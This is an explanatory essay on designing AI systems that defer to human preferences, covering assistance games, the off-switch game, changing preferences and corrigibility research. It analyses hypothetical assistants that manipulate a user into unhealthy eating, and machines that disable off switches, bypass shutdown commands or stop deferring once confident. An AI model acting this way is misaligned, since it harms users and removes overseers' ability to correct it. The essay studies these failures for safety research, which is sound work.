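# Designing AI systems that defer to human preferences and shape how those preferences form

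## What would it mean for an AI to serve human preferences, and where do preferences come from?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want. In one influential proposal, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that machines should have no goals of their own and should aim only to satisfy human preferences. They should start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to ask before it acts and to accept correction. The proposal works best if people already have their preferences and the machine only has to discover them. Recommender systems, which choose what a person sees next, and chatbots make that harder to assume, because people partly work out what they want while using them.

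### The standard model and Russell's alternative

Russell starts from a definition of intelligence used in both AI and economics: an agent is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. In the engineering practice that follows from this definition, which he calls the standard model, people fix the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner gets a destination and a measure for each road, such as time or distance, then searches for the route with the lowest total. A game-playing program gets the score and learns by trial and error which moves raise it.

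An AI system needs the right objective, but outside laboratories and games like chess, people can seldom write one down completely. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that anyone asked what they want from a self-driving car will say "collision avoidance". Yet a very safe car drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has been stuck in San Francisco behind a car that had stalled to avoid something like a drifting plastic bag.

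The more capable a machine is, the more harm a wrong objective can do. In a 2003 thought experiment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent robot that is given the goal of making paper clips and turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. Such a machine would also have reason to gather resources and to resist anyone trying to stop it, because it can't make paper clips when it is off. Russell traces the mistake to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's objectives. In his view, that definition suits humans, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but engineers are wrong to apply it to machines, which have no such entitlement.

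He therefore proposes three principles, here in paraphrase:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

A machine is "uncertain" about what a person wants, in the technical sense used here, when it assigns probabilities to different hypotheses about those wants and revises the probabilities as the person acts. If no further evidence could arrive, this uncertainty would change little, because the machine could average over its hypotheses and pursue the result as a fixed objective. When more evidence is coming, doing so is a mistake, because asking a question or pausing may reveal which hypothesis is true. Russell and his colleagues study such cases in models called assistance games, where the human and the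 machine share one payoff but only the human knows what it is.

### The basic terms

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome over another, such as soup over a burger for lunch. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers, such as 2 for the soup and 1 for the burger. Not every set of rankings allows this. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, examined the conditions that the theory of rational choice imposes. One is transitivity, which means that a person who prefers soup to a burger and a burger to a salad must also prefer soup to salad. Another, which they call invariance, is that the ranking must not depend on how someone describes the options. Theorists took invariance so much for granted that they often left it unstated.

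In machine learning the usual word is reward, and the numbers typically arrive step by step. A lunch-ordering assistant might receive one point whenever its user rates a meal well. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its action in each situation, for instance "order soup on weekdays". Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, that is, the highest expected value of

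Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the system's action and sₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows. The function R carries no time index. The same rule judges the first lunch and the thousandth, so the formula has no place for a user whose tastes have moved in between. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, identify this static-preference assumption as a common feature of existing alignment techniques.

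Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to make chatbots serve human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then tune the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to pick the warmer of two answers, the chatbot becomes warmer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this procedure assumes that each rater has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling many raters recovers the true signal where they disagree. Critics have mostly questioned the pooling, but Ghafouri and colleagues think the problem can start earlier, because a rater may not have had a preference at all.

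### Layers, and changes of mind

Russell's principles treat behaviour as evidence of preferences, but one act can reflect several preferences, which may conflict. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on psychology, economics and sociology to distinguish four layers of preference. People have immediate urges, such as a craving for something salty. They have practical goals, which stay the same even when they switch from one means to another. They have commitments tied to their sense of who they are, including views about which of their urges should win. They also hold abstract values, such as security or benevolence, which differ less between cultures than surface tastes do. An order for chips at eleven at night is good evidence of an urge but poor evidence of the other layers, so a machine that observes only the order cannot tell how much weight the person would want the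 urge to have.

Each layer also changes. Kanwal and Tran cite surveys in which values differ between generations in line with how economically secure people were when young. They also cite research on the life span, which finds that adolescents care more about novelty and their peers' approval, while older adults turn towards close relationships. Hunger and scarcity shift preferences within hours. People also often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak.

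Present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate, changes preferences in a regular way. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) give a worked example in *Predicting Hunger*. Suppose a healthy snack yields 25 units of benefit now and 200 later, an unhealthy one yields 100 now and 100 later, and a person counts any benefit that is not immediate at half its value. At the moment of eating, the person prefers the unhealthy snack, which is worth 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, to the healthy one, which is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125. A week earlier, none of the benefits is immediate, so the person halves them all and prefers the healthy snack, at 112.5 to 100. The person therefore plans to eat the healthy snack but chooses the unhealthy one when the time comes, without having learned anything new about either.

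Read and van Leeuwen tested this on 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. They offered each a free snack for a set time one week later, either fruit (apples and bananas) or junk food (chocolate bars, crisps and nuts). When they came back with the snacks, they let everyone choose again. About half had planned to eat fruit. Between 62 and 82 per cent of these, depending on the group, switched to junk food, while at most 8 per cent of those who had planned on junk food switched to fruit. Some of the groups were small (the 82 per cent is nine people out of eleven), but in all four, people who had planned on fruit were more likely to switch.

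People's hunger when they were asked also affected what they chose for a time when they would not be hungry. Among people choosing a snack for just after lunch the following week, 44 per cent of those who were hungry when asked picked an unhealthy one, compared with 26 per cent of those who had just eaten.

Read and van Leeuwen doubt that the planners simply failed to foresee their own cravings. Some participants were equally hungry, or equally full, on both occasions and could have predicted their later wishes from their present ones, yet they too planned more healthily than they ate. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette, because they were willing to demand self-control of themselves later but not now. On that reading, the plan and the switch are both sincere, and the behaviour gives no reason to treat either as the real preference.

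### Preferences that form when someone asks

When a choice is less familiar or more serious than choosing a snack, the way the question is worded can help produce the answer. McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery carried a risk of early death but better odds of being alive after five years. Some respondents read that 90 of 100 people live through surgery and the period after it, and that all 100 live through radiation. Others read the same facts stated as deaths, with 10 of 100 dying from surgery or in the period after it and none dying during radiation. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18 per cent favoured radiation when the outcomes were given as survival, and 44 per cent when they were given as deaths. The wording affected experienced physicians no less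 than patients.

Findings related to this one have held up, though some others from that era of psychology have not. In the best-known version, people choose between a programme that saves 200 of 600 lives for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone, or between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that the wording affects choices by about 0.6 standard deviations, which is comparable to moving a rate from 36 to 64 per cent, and cites a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries that found much the same. In one experiment, however, the effect disappeared when the sure option stated both how many would live and how many would die, and recasting persuasive messages in terms of gains or losses has had very small effects. Kühberger also resists the conclusion that people who respond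 to wording are simply irrational.

The form of a question can matter as much as its wording. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino in which gamblers considered two bets, each worth nine chips on average. The first offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. People picked the two about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87 per cent of those who had picked the first put a higher price on the second, reversing their preference. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the result by controlling for thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh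 penalties for inconsistency. This suggests that people can make their preferences consistent when they have practice and an incentive.

Slovic concludes that people often build a preference while answering a question, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. He borrows a comparison from earlier work on surveys about the value of the environment, which likened those who ask such questions more to architects than to archaeologists because they help build values rather than uncover them. A chatbot that asks its user "would you like the quick option or the thorough one?" can likewise help build the preference it asks about.

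Ghafouri and colleagues examined two collections of human ratings of chatbot answers and removed the raters who answered most inconsistently. This reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the shift may reflect an outlook the removed raters shared rather than noise. Either way, a developer who trains a model on such ratings is fitting it partly to a decision about which raters to keep.

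People still have real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues say that a real preference lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person later does, and fits with the person's related attitudes. Many judgements meet these criteria, particularly where one answer is plainly better than another. Contested and value-laden judgements are the least likely to meet them, and alignment depends most on those judgements.

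### Alice and her assistant

Carroll and colleagues combine these difficulties in a thought experiment. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The assistant can follow her original instruction, which anticipated this request, or respect what she wants now.

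So far the example resembles the Amsterdam experiment, except that a machine hands out the snacks. Carroll and colleagues then add a second version, in which the developers have trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. In training it has learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to higher satisfaction than continually urging her to eat well. The best policy under that objective is to ignore her original wishes, calm her down and support a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, although when she gave the first instruction she would have been horrified by it and called it manipulation.

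The assistant can influence Alice in this way without being programmed to deceive her. This is a problem for Russell's approach because, if behaviour is the source of information about preferences, Alice's cheerful orders for fast food count as evidence that she prefers it. By then she may actually prefer it, but the assistant's own conduct led to those orders. A machine that learns from her behaviour without accounting for its effect on that behaviour will mistake its own influence for her preference.

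Forbidding all influence would be a poor remedy. An assistant that explained Alice's diagnosis to her would change what she wants, and so would a good doctor. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to form tastes and values, and public health campaigns try to weaken the desire to smoke. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the person may be the main purpose of tutoring and therapy systems. They find it hard to say whether the change should be judged by Alice's earlier preferences or her later ones.

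Russell lists "the plasticity of human preferences" among the open problems of his own approach. He sees a philosophical problem, how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change, and a practical one, how to ensure that a machine has no incentive to change them into something easier to satisfy. He suggested to Quanta Magazine that machines could learn people's "meta-preferences", their views about which ways of changing their minds are acceptable. Alice may hold such views, but she may also form them in conversation with the assistant. If deference only means doing what she now asks, the assistant that soothed her worries away defers to her perfectly. That leaves open what deference should mean when the system has helped to form the preference it defers to.

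## Why would a machine that is unsure what people want let them stop it?

Russell and his colleagues proved that a machine that aims to serve a person does better, by its own objective, if it lets her switch it off. The proof, which builds on the assistance game, assumes that she already knows what she wants and that the machine can't change her mind.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers the reward function behind the behaviour. Using this technique to align a machine has two problems. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would try to get coffee for itself in the morning instead of for its owner. Second, the technique assumes that people act as they would if nobody were learning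 from them. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches a watching robot little. The robot would learn more if she showed it where she keeps the spare coffee, and if it could ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

They therefore defined the two-player game that researchers now usually call an assistance game. It runs as follows:

1. Chance draws a starting situation and a parameter θ, which stands for the human's preferences. The human sees θ. The machine knows only how probable each value of θ was.
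2. At each step, both players see the current situation s and choose their actions, a_H for the human and a_R for the machine.
3. Both receive the same payoff, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).
4. Each sees what the other did, the situation changes, and the next step begins.

The machine updates its belief about θ, the person's preferences, by Bayes' rule. After seeing an action, it multiplies the probability it gave each value of θ by how likely a person with those preferences would be to act that way, then rescales the results so they sum to one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is a best pair of policies that depends only on the current situation and the machine's present belief about θ, so the machine needs to remember nothing else about the past. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with private information, though it can still be very hard.

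### Why teaching, questions and caution pay

The human teaches and the machine learns because doing so raises their shared payoff, not because the rules require it. In an example from the same paper, a human and a robot make paper clips and staples. A paper clip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, and can then make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

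Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each item, worth 1. But the robot would infer from two staples that she clearly prefers them and would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it infers that she has almost no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on the items she makes herself and gains 4.1 on the ones the robot makes. Under the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), whereas someone acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

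The machine has the same kind of reason to ask questions, since an answer may improve everything it does afterwards. In slides on the Future of Life Institute website (2019), Russell says that when both players play well, the human teaches, and the robot asks questions, asks permission, defers and lets the human switch it off.

A machine that expects to learn more later about what people want has reason to be cautious now. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses an assistance game in which the machine acts for a while before it learns the true reward function. The best policy balances the reward the machine expects under its current beliefs against its ability to do well later, whichever reward function is the true one. The balance depends on how likely the machine is to learn the true function at each step. For example, a cleaning robot that does not know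 whether its owner values an old vase has reason to leave it alone, because it can throw the vase away next week but can't undo breaking it.

These results describe the best that two players could do if someone could program both, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is impossible when one is a person. The results also assume that the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops that assumption and simulates people who are still learning what rewards them. A helper that ignores their learning can leave them worse off than no helper.

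### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem of control to a single decision. The machine is considering an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, although she could not have written it into the program beforehand, and the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine can act at once, which bypasses her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, in which case she either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch. Both players receive these payoffs:

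| Machine's move | If the human presses the switch | If she lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |

Write π(U) for the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] on average, where E stands for the expected value under the machine's beliefs. Without waiting, the machine can have the better of E[U], from acting, and 0, from switching off. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

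Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

A perfectly rational human allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. By Theorem 1, Δ is never negative with such a human, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action might help but might also do harm. Waiting improves on acting at once because the human stops the action in the bad cases, so the gain is the harm avoided. It improves on switching off because the human allows the action in the good cases, and there the gain is the benefit kept. Δ is the smaller of these two gains. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if good and bad outcomes are both possible.

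Suppose an assistant is about to delete a folder of old files. There is a 0.7 probability that the files are junk and deleting them is worth +10 to their owner, and a 0.3 probability that she still needs them and deleting them is worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a perfectly rational owner is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

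The incentive to wait is 7 − 1 = 6, which is exactly the expected harm that her veto prevents (0.3 × 20).

Decision theorists would call this the value of information, meaning how much better someone can expect to do by learning a fact before choosing instead of after. Free information never has negative value to someone who can ignore it. In the off-switch game, the machine learns from the owner's decision whether U is positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their proof as exactly analogous to this older result.

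The argument still holds if the machine is almost certain that it is right, but its incentive to wait becomes small. If the chance that the owner needs the files falls to 0.01, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so Δ is only 0.2. The game assumes that the delay does no harm. If waiting were worth even 0.5 less to the owner, the machine would serve her better by acting.

Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the machine has a reason to leave the switch working and no reason to press it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result when the human is rational and the machine estimates her utilities from what she communicates.

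### Why uncertainty alone is not enough

Suppose that lightning, rather than the owner, decides whether the assistant with the folder gets switched off while it waits. Lightning strikes with probability 0.3, the same as the probability that she would have pressed the switch. Waiting is now worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, which is less than the 1 the assistant gets by acting at once, so the incentive to wait is −0.3. The assistant is as uncertain as before, but it no longer gains by waiting, because lightning is as likely to interrupt a good clear-out as a bad one and so carries no information about U.

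More generally, if the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p regardless of its value, waiting yields pE[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the machine never has a positive reason to wait for a person if its designers model her as an ordinary part of the environment that presses the switch at some fixed rate. It has a reason only if it treats her choice as evidence about what she wants. Real people make mistakes and may know less than the machine, which makes their choices weaker evidence.

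*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes a different criticism, that the theorem applies only to a machine already trying to optimize the human's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem. This is fair, because the theorem derives deference from that objective but gives no method for instilling it. A machine unsure how to maximize advertising revenue would gain nothing from a user's objection unless the objection carried information about revenue.

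Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their game is limited because the machine can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Designers can't solve these problems by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds a machine for an unknown customer and chooses how unsure it is. More uncertainty gave the machine a stronger incentive to wait, but it served the customer best when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Beyond that point it became less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

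### AssistanceZero

For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten types of block (counting air as one). The person and the assistant share a score, which rises by one for each change that brings the building closer to the blueprint and falls by one for each change that takes it further away.

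A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, the assistant usually placed blocks incorrectly, so the easiest thing for it to learn was to build almost nothing. Scoring it only on its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might score higher by stopping the person from working so that it could do the work itself.

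AssistanceZero, their own method, separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. Such a search depends on the value of each move and what will happen next. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden goal, so a neural network has to estimate them from what has happened so far. The network estimates which type of block belongs in each cell, what the person will do next, and how well the rest of the game will go. It also suggests promising moves. The search combines these outputs to find moves that do well on average over the goals that remain plausible. For example, when a player marked out the edges of a foundation, the assistant dug out the rest.

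The network also needs a simulated person to train with. Simulated people who pursued the blueprint almost perfectly were poor predictors of what real players did. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five players.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with an assistant whose training was similar to the early stages of a chatbot's. It first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, then learned to imitate an expert human helper. A simulated person needed about 245 actions alone, 241 with this assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. The imitation-trained assistant built around 3 per cent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26 per cent. The researchers did not test RLHF because raters would struggle to say whether a single step to the left is more helpful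 than a single step up. The experiment therefore shows a large advantage over imitation, but not how AssistanceZero would compare with full RLHF.

Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions, in varying order, after a practice round. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. AssistanceZero showed several behaviours that nobody had programmed. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it treated this as a correction and removed the rest.

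The experimenters gave each of these players a blueprint of a house and displayed it on the screen. The players therefore weren't working out what kind of house they wanted, and an assistant could misread their goal but could hardly change it.

### Questions at a price

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to chatbots. One language model would play a person with a task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that only convinced the person it had succeeded would score badly, and it would have a reason to ask about anything unclear.

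*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models without further training. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the expected improvement is greater than a penalty for taking the user's time. The off-switch game uses the same calculation without that penalty.

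They tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has preferences the assistant isn't told about, such as using non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of these preferences. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less when the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, since a correction also provides information. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions when set to reason for longer, and seemed to use the extra reasoning to polish their answers. All the replies in these tests came from simulated users. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it can't plan a series of questions.

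Developers can also train a model to make this trade-off. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used conversations with a simulated user to train an assistant to choose between guessing what the user meant, answering several interpretations and asking for clarification. They told the assistant the penalty for asking a question and for each word it wrote.

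### Guarantees for players who learn as they go

None of these systems has been proven to end up helping well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first such proof for an efficient method. In its version of the game, a human and an assistant play T rounds. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They start with no common language, so the assistant has to learn what her actions mean while she learns how it responds.

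They compare the two players with the best fixed pair of policies that anyone could have picked with hindsight. They prove that the players will earn at least 1 − 1/e of that pair's total reward, or about 63 per cent, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero. Ignoring constants, which depend on the number of actions, it would be 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and about 0.03 after a million. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human signal a new policy, the total shortfall grows only as the square root of T, which would be 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63 per cent unless randomized programs can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists doubt.

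The proof requires finite sets of preferences and actions. The assistant must see the reward after every round, as if it could tell how well each response had served the human. The human must also follow an algorithm, in which she repeatedly computes a good joint plan from her past preferences and plays her own half of it. People don't do this, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to a chatbot and its user.

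Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the human's preference change from round to round, whereas θ stays the same in the 2016 game. But they fix the whole sequence of preferences before play begins, so the assistant can't affect it. They also prove that without this restriction their guarantee can fail. In one game, there are five possible preferences but the human has only four signals, and the players score when the assistant names the current preference. With hindsight, some fixed code would have been right in at least 80 per cent of rounds. But an opponent who chooses each preference in response to earlier play can hold the players to 50 per cent on average. The guarantee requires 63 per cent of 80, which is slightly more than 50, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Real changes of taste are seldom so hostile, so an assistant might still learn to help someone whose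 preferences respond to it, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

Even a good score would mean less in that case, because the measure compares the players with others who face the same sequence of preferences, including any that the assistant caused. An assistant like Alice's, which soothed her until fast food satisfied her, could match the best pair of policies for the tastes she ended up with, and the shortfall would not show that the assistant had changed her tastes.

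## When does a preference-serving machine stop deferring?

The off-switch theorem gives a machine a reason to defer to a person who never errs about what she wants, knows everything relevant that the machine knows, and can rank any two outcomes. It also assumes that the machine's hypotheses about her include the truth. If any of these conditions fails, the machine may serve its objective better by ignoring her, even though her preferences never change.

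### People who make mistakes

The assistant with the folder of old files could expect 7 from waiting for a perfectly rational owner and 1 from deleting the files at once. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she needs the files. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−20) = 7 − 13e.

This is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so an owner whose answers are only a little better than a coin toss is still worth asking.

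She has much less room for error when the assistant is more confident. If the chance that she needs the files is 0.01 instead of 0.3, waiting is better than acting only if she errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. If the assistant is certain that the files are junk, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e), so any chance of error makes waiting worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a machine that is certain of the human's preferences should wait only if the human is perfectly rational, and even then it gains nothing by waiting.

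People are less likely to err when more is at stake. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" human, who lets an action worth U go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The number β measures how unreliable the owner is. At β = 10, she would approve a useful deletion 73 per cent of the time and a harmful one 12 per cent of the time, and waiting would be worth about 4.4. As β grows, her chance of approving either kind of deletion approaches 50 per cent.

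If the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait for such a person is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess, and π′(U) is the rate at which her chance of approving an action rises with its value. The machine would lose |μ| Pr(C) if she overruled it at random. Her judgement adds a benefit of σ² E[π′(U)], because she tends to overrule the machine when it is wrong. As the machine learns, σ² shrinks towards zero and so does this benefit, but the loss from her mistakes remains.

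Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, and most people would agree. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and a toddler who presses the switch provides almost no evidence about the car's driving, because the child couldn't tell if something were wrong. Under the same formula, however, an overconfident machine would treat a competent adult like the toddler.

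The machine also needs a model of the kinds of mistakes a person makes. The Amsterdam office workers who planned to eat fruit and then took chocolate weren't choosing at random. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that a program infers people's rewards much better if it assumes even roughly the right type of irrationality than if it assumes random noise. Some irrational behaviour reveals more about a person's rewards than rational behaviour would, but the program needs a precise model of the irrationality to use that information. Such a model makes a person's answers more useful to the machine, but it also gives the machine more occasions to overrule her, because it helps the machine work out what she wants when her answer is wrong.

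### Learning until there is nothing left to ask

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a person and decides whether to follow each one. It treats the orders as evidence about her preferences and picks the action that looks best given all her orders so far. They prove that, on average, this robot never does worse than one that obeys every order. The best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows her only when her order is the best one available. The less rational she is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it also takes longer to learn from her.

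Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has an objection to Russell's programme called fully updated deference. Instead of deferring to a person who knows more about its goal, a machine can keep running, learn what she knows by watching her, and then pursue the goal itself.

Suppose the owner of the files errs 10 per cent of the time, so waiting for her is worth 5.7. The assistant discovers a log that shows for certain whether she needs the files. Reading the log and acting on it is worth 7, so if the log won't be available until tomorrow, the assistant has a reason to avoid being switched off today.

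Designers can't keep a machine deferring by making human behaviour uninformative. The machine would then learn nothing about what someone wants from seeing them reach for the off switch, so it would have no reason to defer. Uncertainty that can never be resolved doesn't help either, because a machine that expects no further evidence acts as if its objective were fixed.

Defenders of Russell's approach can reply that the assistant serves its owner well in this example. It deletes the files if they are junk and keeps them if she needs them, as she would have done without her mistakes. If a machine has correctly learned what its owner wants, she loses little when it stops asking, but she is in danger if it has learned the wrong thing and is just as confident.

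Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates that danger with a machine that intends to cover the universe in paper clips of humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure what the colour is. It could question people about colours for years without doubting the paper clips, because all of its hypotheses include them. The reply therefore answers only part of the objection. Uncertainty keeps a machine correctable only on matters its designers left it uncertain about, and people most need an off switch when the designers have overlooked something.

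### When the machine's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of this kind. CIRL is the original name for assistance games. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. But in one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error and the machine computes 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both higher than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human orders.

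The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases. The human loses 50 in each of these, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95 per cent of cases can't make up the loss, and she does worse on average than if she had never used the machine.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't change what the faulty machine does. The machine can treat the command as evidence about θ, but it believes that carrying on is better than shutting down at either value of θ. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply because it requires the machine to reach correct beliefs about what the human wants.

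Researchers call a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the reasons most agents have to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible machine to an employee who uses legal technicalities or manipulation to avoid being fired. Carey tried several ways of making the faulty machine corrigible:

- Programmers can hard-code the machine to shut down on command. The human can then order the safe action first and a shutdown if the machine disobeys. This yields 1 when the machine works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. The fix fails if the machine finds a way to bypass the situation in which the command would reach it.
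- A large reward for shutting down removes the reason to bypass the command, but a machine that works properly now prefers to shut down as well, so it is useless.
- Under a scheme called utility indifference, the machine receives for shutting down whatever it would have expected from carrying on. In the simple version Carey examined, the machine accepts the command if bypassing it has even a slight cost, and bypasses it if doing so brings a slight benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

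Designers can respond by keeping the machine's prior beliefs broad enough to cover whatever people might care about. Milli and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a simulated human who cared about ten features of each action, as a passenger might care about speed and comfort. A robot whose model also included irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct model, and it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model lacked some of the real features was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

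Milli and colleagues also gave the robot a way to detect when its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether its model would have led it to follow that order if the order were its only evidence. If the model fails this check too often, the robot keeps obeying. The check improved the robot's performance when features were missing and didn't reduce it otherwise.

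Carey replies that the check works only if the rest of the model is sound. A robot might be unable to distinguish two actions, one good and one bad, and so treat them as the same. If it watches the human choose the good one every time, it concludes that it predicts her perfectly and then takes the bad one forever. If the good action is to shut down, the robot will never obey an instruction to do so. To rule out every such error, a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and Carey thinks the calculations would be intractable.

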